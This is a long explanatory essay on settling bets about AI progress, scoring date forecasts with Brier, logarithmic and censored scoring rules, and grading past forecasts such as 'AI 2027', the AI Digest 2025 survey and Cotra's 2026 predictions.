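Better tests would not end all such disputes. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks and which humans. Bettors can let a panel decide, as Marcus and Brundage did, or choose a measurable effect such as GDP, as Moll and MacAskill did. A panel can notice when a system meets the bet's wording but lacks the ability it was meant to test, though the panel's verdict is harder to predict. A GDP figure leaves much less to argue about but may not reflect the change the bettors had in mind.

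### Why "no" takes longer than "yes"

MacAskill's side could win the growth bet as early as next year, but Moll's side cannot win until early 2034, when the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 appears. Most bets on AI dates likewise settle as "yes" once a single event happens, but settle as "no" only after the whole period has passed.

This makes an early count of results misleading. If 100 ten-year bets are each on an event with an even chance of happening within the period and a constant hazard rate, about 29 of the events will have happened after five years. Optimists will then have won about 29 bets and sceptics none, although each side will eventually win about 50. Early concessions such as Barnett's add to the imbalance if sceptics concede when they expect to lose but optimists wait for the deadline.

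The sceptics become more likely to win as time passes without explosive growth, even though nobody pays them in the meantime. If the growth bet began with a 20% chance of a "yes" and the hazard rate is constant, a period without explosive growth through the end of 2030 lowers that chance to about 9%. The chance should fall less if explosive growth is more likely in the later years, as people who expect AI to improve steadily would think.

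The optimists also get repeated chances to claim victory, because they can check each new model against the criteria. One lenient ruling can wrongly give them the win, as almost happened in Alexander's bet. A named judge and a rule for close calls reduce this risk. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace a single long bet with a series of two-year contracts to avoid a long wait.

A long wait can also make a good bet unattractive. Someone who deposited $3,000 in 2022 to win $1,000 in 2030 would earn 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, even if they were certain to win. One commenter complained that index funds would do better. The growth bettors avoid this because they keep their money until the bet is settled.

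### Bets that cannot pay after a catastrophe

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone cannot collect after being proved right, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he describes the terms he agreed in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms. Caplan gave him $250, and Colbourn will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives.

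Colbourn also made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He received €10,000 in 2024 and owes €20,000 in early 2028 if humanity is still alive. Without interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%, because he then has an even chance of repaying double. His opponent estimated that €10,000 in shares would grow by about 20% over the same period. If Colbourn could earn the same return, €20,000 in 2028 would be worth about €16,700 in 2024, and he would break even at 40%.

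An ordinary bank loan would often suit the pessimist better. It wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended either, and the bank may ask for much less than double the amount back. The bet makes financial sense mainly for someone who cannot borrow enough elsewhere. Others may accept it to show that they mean what they say, which is the reason given by one person who bet against Barnett and Besiroglu.

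Prepayment also shifts the risk of nonpayment to Caplan, who has to rely on Colbourn to have the money in 2030, although someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Under the bet's criterion, Caplan would win if AI took control of the world but left some people alive, even though money might then be useless to both bettors and Yudkowsky would have been right about most of what he feared.

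In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, Kokotajlo (posting as kokotajlod, 2020) suggested stakes other than money. He would pay someone with longer timelines now, and that person would promise that, if they later came to agree with him, they would publicly admit he was right and give him a platform. Alternatively, he would pay for two hours of discussion about their reasons. The first arrangement is useful only if people change their minds while there is still time to act.

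## How forecasts of dates are scored

A settled bet shows which side won, but not how good either forecast was. Someone who gave the event a 51% chance collects as much as someone who gave it 99% on the same bet. A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number, so we can compare forecasters who never bet against each other.

Suppose that in early 2022 two people forecast when the same AI capability will arrive. Both assume a constant hazard rate, but the early forecaster's median arrival date is 8 years away and the late forecaster's is 28. The probability of no arrival within t years is then 2^(−t/M), where M is the median in years. The early forecaster gives a 35% chance of arrival within five years, and the late forecaster gives 12%.

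### Scores for yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

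| Does the capability arrive within five years? | Early forecaster (35%) | Late forecaster (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if yes | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Brier score if no | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic score if yes | 1.05 | 2.15 |
| Logarithmic score if no | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. If the early forecaster believes 35%, reporting 35% gives an expected Brier score of 0.2275, while reporting either 20% or 50% raises it to 0.25. A rule that penalized forecasts by the plain distance between p and y would not be proper, because someone who believed 35% would then expect to score best by reporting 0%.

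The two rules can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose one of 20 events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance averages 0.050 on the Brier score and 0.35 on the logarithmic score. Another who gave each a 15% chance averages 0.058 and 0.25, which is a worse Brier score but a better logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty much more severely when it is wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so people should choose the rule before they see the results.

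### Scoring a whole timeline

For a forecast of a date, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the entire distribution with the date on which the event happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by time t, T is the actual time of arrival, and the term in braces switches from 0 to 1 at T. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline over time. Suppose a forecaster's cumulative probability is 20% throughout the first year, 50% throughout the second, 80% throughout the third and 100% after that. If the event happens at the end of the second year, the score is 0.2² + 0.5² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.33 years. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the number of years between that date and the actual arrival.

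If the capability arrives after six years, the early forecaster has a CRPS of 2.4 years and the late forecaster 15.0. Most of the late forecaster's score comes from the long tail of the forecast, which gives a large probability to dates decades after the event. Counting only the first ten years reduces the scores to 1.4 and 2.7. The CRPS measures how far a forecast was from the truth in years, which is useful to anyone who planned around the forecast. The likelihood ratio, which follows directly from the logarithmic score, is more suitable for judging how strongly the result favours one forecaster over the other.

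### When the answer is "not yet"

Most forecasts about advanced AI are censored, meaning people have to judge them before the event has happened. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to score such forecasts, which is to cut them off where the observations stop. Everything after today becomes a single outcome, "not yet", and the forecaster gets credit for the probability they gave it.

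The early forecaster gave a 65% probability to five years passing without the event, and the late forecaster gave 88%, a ratio of 1.36 in favour of the late forecaster. If five years do pass without it, an observer who began by trusting both equally should put 58% on the late forecaster's view.

The early forecaster gave the sixth year a probability of 5.4%, and the late forecaster gave it 2.2%. If the capability arrives during that year instead, the evidence favours the early forecaster by a factor of 2.5, or 2.4 if it arrives at the very end of the year. This factor already includes the evidence from the five quiet years.

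| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Forecaster it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No event after 5 years | 1.4 | Late |
| No event after 10 years | 1.9 | Late |
| No event after 20 years | 3.4 | Late |
| Event in year 1 | 3.4 | Early |
| Event in year 6 | 2.5 | Early |
| Event in year 16 | 1.3 | Early |

One date is therefore only weak evidence for either view, even though their medians are twenty years apart. No arrival date can favour the early forecaster by more than 3.5 to 1, and it would take 37 years without the event to favour the late forecaster by 10 to 1. If both made similar forecasts about many unrelated events and were scored after five years, it would take about 16 to 21 events on average to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1.

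These ratios depend on the assumption of constant hazard rates. If both forecasters keep their medians but think the hazard rate rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the late forecaster gives the event only a 2% chance of happening in the first five years. An event in year six would then favour the early forecaster by a factor of 9, while five years without the event would still favour the late forecaster by a factor of only 1.3. An early event can be strong evidence against a forecaster who had almost ruled it out, but a few years without one are rarely much evidence for or against any forecaster.

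Censoring is easy to handle wrongly. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, proposed a version of the CRPS for censored data and said it was proper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it is not, and proved that the censored logarithmic score is. The 2018 rule scores the whole forecast if the event happens before the cut-off, but only the part before the cut-off if it doesn't. With a five-year cut-off and an event in year three, the tail after year five would add 15.8 years to the late forecaster's score. The forecaster could avoid this penalty by claiming that the event was certain to happen just after year five, and would receive no penalty at all if it didn't happen before the cut-off. Jonkers and colleagues' version scores only the part before the cut-off in both cases.

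Their method also assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to the event. This assumption fails if someone reviews old forecasts because an impressive model has just come out.

### Rewards that arrive with the event

Even a proper rule can encourage dishonest forecasts if forecasters are rewarded as soon as the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that someone who prefers early rewards then does best by overstating the probability of early arrival. With a constant hazard rate and a question that stays open for a century or so, their formula amounts to adding the forecaster's discount rate to the hazard rate. The late forecaster's hazard rate is about 2.5% a year. If their discount rate is 5%, they maximise their reward by reporting a hazard rate of 7.5%, which gives a median of 9 years instead of 28.

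Few people would distort a forecast that much, but Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters do respond to this incentive. Paying everyone on one fixed date would remove it, because the same discount would apply whatever happened. But a payment thirty years away gives people little reason to work on their forecasts now.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky thought a sudden leap in AI ability was more likely than Christiano did. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability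 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and when he didn't give a higher figure, Christiano used 16%.

The gold-medal scores that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 seemed to settle the question in Yudkowsky's favour. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Some doubt remained about the wording, because Yudkowsky had once said the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted the stricter condition that the AI exist before the contest. The Manifold market on the question eventually resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

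The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky, or one bit in Christiano's terms. Without a gold medal, it would have been 0.92/0.84 = 1.1 in favour of Christiano, or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted them equally should now put 67% on Yudkowsky's view, but only if the two percentages represent their wider views about AI.

A factor of 2 seems too large for deciding whose general picture of AI to trust. Christiano described the question as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought a win for Yudkowsky should raise his standing relative to Christiano's by a factor of about 1.05, which seems more accurate, since neither man had spent much effort on the question.

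Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who gave it a 30% chance beat him by a factor of 1.9, nearly the factor by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

Christiano had said in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts about AI. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3. Writing down such numbers beforehand is good practice, because it's hard to judge afterwards how surprised to be.

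### Many questions, one trend

Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets. If ten independent results each favoured the same forecaster by a factor of 2, together they would favour that forecaster by about 1,000 to 1. Results on AI questions are seldom independent, because a better general model raises scores on most benchmarks at once. The pace of progress in a given year will therefore make someone who expects fast progress right or wrong about many questions together.

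A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry about as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between the forecast errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.8. This roughly corrects the combined ratio from 1,000 to 2^1.8, or 3.5. Asking a hundred such questions wouldn't help much, since the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

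Even a small correlation between questions can change how a set of forecasts should be judged. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Forecasters had expected about 17 of the developments, and 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have a probability of 2.5%, which suggests that the forecasters expected too many developments. But Dillon warns that the questions probably weren't independent. With an average correlation of only 0.1, the probability rises to about 19%, so the result would not be surprising.

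Scorers should group questions by what drives the answers and count each group roughly once. For example, the AI Digest survey for 2025 asked about five benchmarks, and Epoch AI points out that scores on them are correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Those five questions should count as one or two tests. Questions about revenue, regulation or robots add more information than a sixth benchmark would.

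### Questions that resolve early

Forecasting questions often resolve as "yes" long before they can resolve as "no", so a record that includes only resolved questions is misleading. Suppose the late forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 50% chance of happening within 28 years, and is exactly right about every hazard rate. After five years, about 12 events have happened. The record includes only those 12 questions, all of which resolved as "yes" after a forecast of 50%, so the forecaster looks far too sceptical.

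Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in data from Metaculus. Only 35 of the 2,018 resolved events had deadlines after the date he collected the data, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent at a given forecast probability.

The effect is larger when most questions have distant deadlines. Dillon also examined 41 Metaculus questions that asked for the date of some AI development, counting the open questions as well as the resolved ones. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Taken alone, those seven would look like a clear sign of unexpectedly fast progress.

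| Forecast probability that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 2 |

In the last three rows, forecasters expected at least six events and four had happened. If anything, progress was slightly slower than they expected, although the numbers are small and one of the open questions perhaps should have resolved.

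Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. This discards information, so he prefers to collect full distributions over time, which people can score up to any date. The late forecaster's distribution implies 12 events in the first five years, which matches the number that occurred. Checking a single probability for a distant deadline in this way requires an assumption about how the hazard rate changes over time. The same 50% probability within 28 years implies 12% in the first five years if the rate is constant, but 2% if it rises steadily from zero.

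### Forecasters with a famous hit

People usually hear of a forecaster because a striking prediction came true. Forecasts get unusual attention after extreme events, so someone who always predicts a calamity can seem more accurate than a skilled forecaster. Hoga and Lehmann describe earlier research on this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose 1,000 people each make a bold prediction about AI. Twenty have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, and the other 980 have a 10% chance. About 10 of the insightful people will be right, along with 98 of the others, so someone known only for having been right once has a 9% chance of being insightful. After three independent correct predictions in a row, the chance rises to 72%. If all three predictions depended on the same trend, the chance could be much closer to 9%.

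Evaluators should choose forecasters before the results are known and score all their predictions, including the forgotten misses. The forecasters should also answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores on different sets of questions reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. For example, someone who forecasts only near-certainties will have an excellent Brier score.

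Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. When they analysed a geopolitical tournament, they adjusted for how long before the outcome each person made a forecast. Forecasts about AI need the same adjustment, because giving a benchmark result a 95% chance a week before its announcement takes much less skill than giving it 60% two years earlier.

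## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so nobody can check forecasts of when it will. The track record consists of older predictions about technology in general and newer predictions about AI, most of which looked about a year ahead. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, sometimes in the same survey.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

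In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), each expert rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

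About 45% of the forecasts passed. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers and communications, such as satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed another 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must therefore have put each of the first 100 above 83%, which would make them hugely overconfident. He adds that many forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. We therefore can't tell whether 45% was better or worse than an informed person would have managed.

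*Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression of someone who had read many old predictions, but no systematic survey supports it. That person thought futurists were usually much better than educated opinion at seeing what would be feasible, but often expected it too soon and had little idea which inventions would sell or how society would change. One reader gives the example of airships, which people wrote about for two centuries before factories built them in numbers. Almost everyone was wrong about what they would be good for.

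### Too slow on mathematics

Forecasters in the first well-known contest on modern AI benchmarks made the opposite error, mostly underestimating progress. In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict future scores on several benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, the set of competition problems later used in Barnett's bet. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, and Chinchilla reached 67.5%. However, they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

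MATH was only a few months old in August 2021, so the forecasters had no trend to extend. Their error shows how badly people can judge a new test, but we can't tell from it whether a trend line would have done better.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and later checked the forecasts on questions that had resolved. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, but the experts, who knew the field, did better than the superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects. Epoch AI mentions a similar result from 2025, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated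 how much AI could help people with biological work.

The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, so these forecasts cannot be scored yet. They do show how researchers' expectations changed.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Date with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
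| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The researchers' forecast date moved by only one year between the first two surveys, which were six years apart, and then by thirteen years in the following year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Either the researchers had been too slow to react to earlier progress or they overreacted to these two products, and we can't tell which from the surveys. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives little weight to such surveys, partly because most experts seem not to have thought deeply about the question.

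### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts for 2025 with the actual outcomes.

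| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
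| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. About 40% of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. These forecasters therefore judged their uncertainty about benchmark scores well but were overconfident about revenue.

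Some of the people who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. This moved the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

The revenue forecasts missed partly because the starting figure was out of date. Better data show that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the start of the year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion from that base, but it grew 4.8-fold.

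The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Forecasters doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could settle that question.

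### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its pace to be compared with actual progress. In February 2026, the forecasters did this themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The calculation compares how long a change took in the story with how long it took in reality. For example, in the story the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

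The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than what AI can do. They therefore averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph its authors had shared, which contained an error. A reader who believed the graph in 2025 would reasonably use the lower figure.

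The authors gave a pace of only 17% for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the figure was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. They had written the story before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, so they had assumed too much uplift in early 2025. By late 2025 they thought uplift had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

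If events unfold at 65% of the story's pace, those it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected slower growth in computing power and research staff. The group later estimated the pace at closer to 75%. By then the companies' revenue was further ahead of the story, and their valuations had roughly caught up with it. At 75%, the same calculation without the adjustment for slower growth gives August 2027 to December 2028.

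The authors considered most of their descriptive predictions on pace. Agents for personal errands had appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents had spread quickly. In the story, however, the leading company is three to nine months ahead, and the authors thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. Someone with less at stake might have judged some of these predictions more harshly. One reader objected that the authors never named the company they thought was leading.

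Another assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, appeared in autumn 2025 and found that after six months, events were only about a month behind the scenario, so progress had run at roughly 83% of the predicted pace. This assessment covers an earlier period and is less formal, so it doesn't contradict the authors' figure of 65%.

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, says he got almost everything right. It lists three exceptions: American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he expected, and a flood of AI-written propaganda did not happen. Many people know the 2021 essay only because so much of it came true.

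Another long forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions: three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. No one can settle the prediction most readers care about, AGI by 2027, until the end of that year at the earliest.

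### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. Even so, she reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and expected revenue of only $17 billion. She then published forecasts for the end of 2026.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, up from less than five when she made it. Within weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. She had also given a 20% chance that horizons would become too long for METR to measure accurately, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

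For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she forecast a score of 169. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast extended the trend. The index has since risen at about 14 points a year, which would take it close to her figure. She also forecast combined revenue of $110 billion, 3.6 times the figure for December 2025. Revenue was growing 8-fold a year early in the year, so this forecast will probably be too low again.

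Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She reviewed these forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
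| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable story game | Probably done | Make an excellent one | Not done |
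| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The last result is debatable. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people who replied to Cotra on X doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves.

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though the counts alone don't show this. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year. That means about 3.7 by mid-August if each task had a constant hazard rate, or about 2.6 if the hazard rate rose steadily from zero. She counted two clear successes, one probable and one arguable. Her impression seems to rest mainly on mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecast. She also notes that tasks that are easy to specify, like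 most of these, tend to be easier for AI.

### How much AI would speed up research

Forecasters had less evidence when they predicted how much AI would accelerate AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. METR's November report then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred.

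Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low, but it is uncertain by how much. METR said that a true factor of 1.3, the top of his range, would not surprise it. It also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR studied only one company, perhaps the one that had accelerated the most.

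Earlier evidence was mixed. In February, METR (2026) reported that biased participation had made its experiment with programmers unreliable. In July, Kwa (2026) noted that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and argued from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February this was among its worst-graded predictions, but in November its authors said that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. The reversal partly reflects real progress and partly a change of measure, from estimates of programmers' productivity to the slope of a capability index, so it is risky to count either grade as a clear hit or miss.

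Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that the 80% horizon on this work grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. Both conclusions could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, without reliably finishing long projects on its own.

### Bold claims that failed

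Many confident short-term predictions have failed because they overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 claims about 2025, of which one was correct and one partly correct. Nine of the ten failures were overestimates.

- Amodei said that within three to six months AI would write 90% of code. The grader judged this false in any sense that matters.
- An enthusiast thought that six more months of work on the AI agent Manus would allow it to replace half of all white-collar jobs.
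- Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. The best reported score was 37.2%.
- A third gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Marcus made the correct prediction, which was about the tasks in his bet with Brundage. The grader points out that the list is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect AI to be impressive. So the list is good evidence about bold public claims but not about forecasters in general.

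The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions since 2018, scoring 31 as hits, 8 as partial hits and 20 as misses. That 53% hit rate is better than Kahn and Wiener's, but it covers a much shorter period, and the report chose its own questions and graded its own answers. How good the rate is also depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

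In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Models passed that level on METR's tasks in February, at a 50% success rate. The equivalent figure on OpenAI's own research tasks was about two hours in October, so his prediction looks right for METR's benchmark but wrong for actual workplace tasks.

Predictions of large economic effects have been the least accurate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The main evidence against this is revenue, which exceeded almost everyone's forecast. Even so, the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was equal to only about 0.1% of US GDP.

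### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Forecast dates for AGI have not moved steadily closer as models' scores rose. The Metaculus median for the first "general AI system" had fallen to 2032 by April 2026. On 4 September, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog gave it as February 2033, although models had kept improving. The median can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. If they assumed a constant hazard rate and learned nothing new, it would move a year later with every year that passed. A slip of a few months between April and September suggests that the news was about as good as they had expected.

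The AI Futures Project's dates swung further, with its members' timelines lengthening during 2025. That November, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. By January 2026, the group expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

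On 10 November 2026, after METR's report, the group reversed course. Its members now think that an AI able to take over AI research, which they call a superhuman AI researcher, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. Zvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival at a little under 50%, and complains that many people are only now making revisions they should have made months earlier.

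Marcus therefore declared a result too early, but the November update doesn't prove him wrong either. It is a new forecast, and the group's forecasts have moved by several years within twelve months before. Anthropic's official prediction is even closer to its deadline. In 2025 the company said it expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. It gave the company some credit for making predictions at all, but said more precise ones would be better.

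### Whether trend lines beat experts

Extending a trend has worked best for forecasts about a year ahead, on broad measures with several years of data. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch index is the clearest example, and the survey's forecast for Cybench was wrong partly because some respondents ignored the trend. But the survey did not score a mechanical extrapolation on the same questions, so nobody has shown that extrapolation would have been more accurate than the human forecasters.

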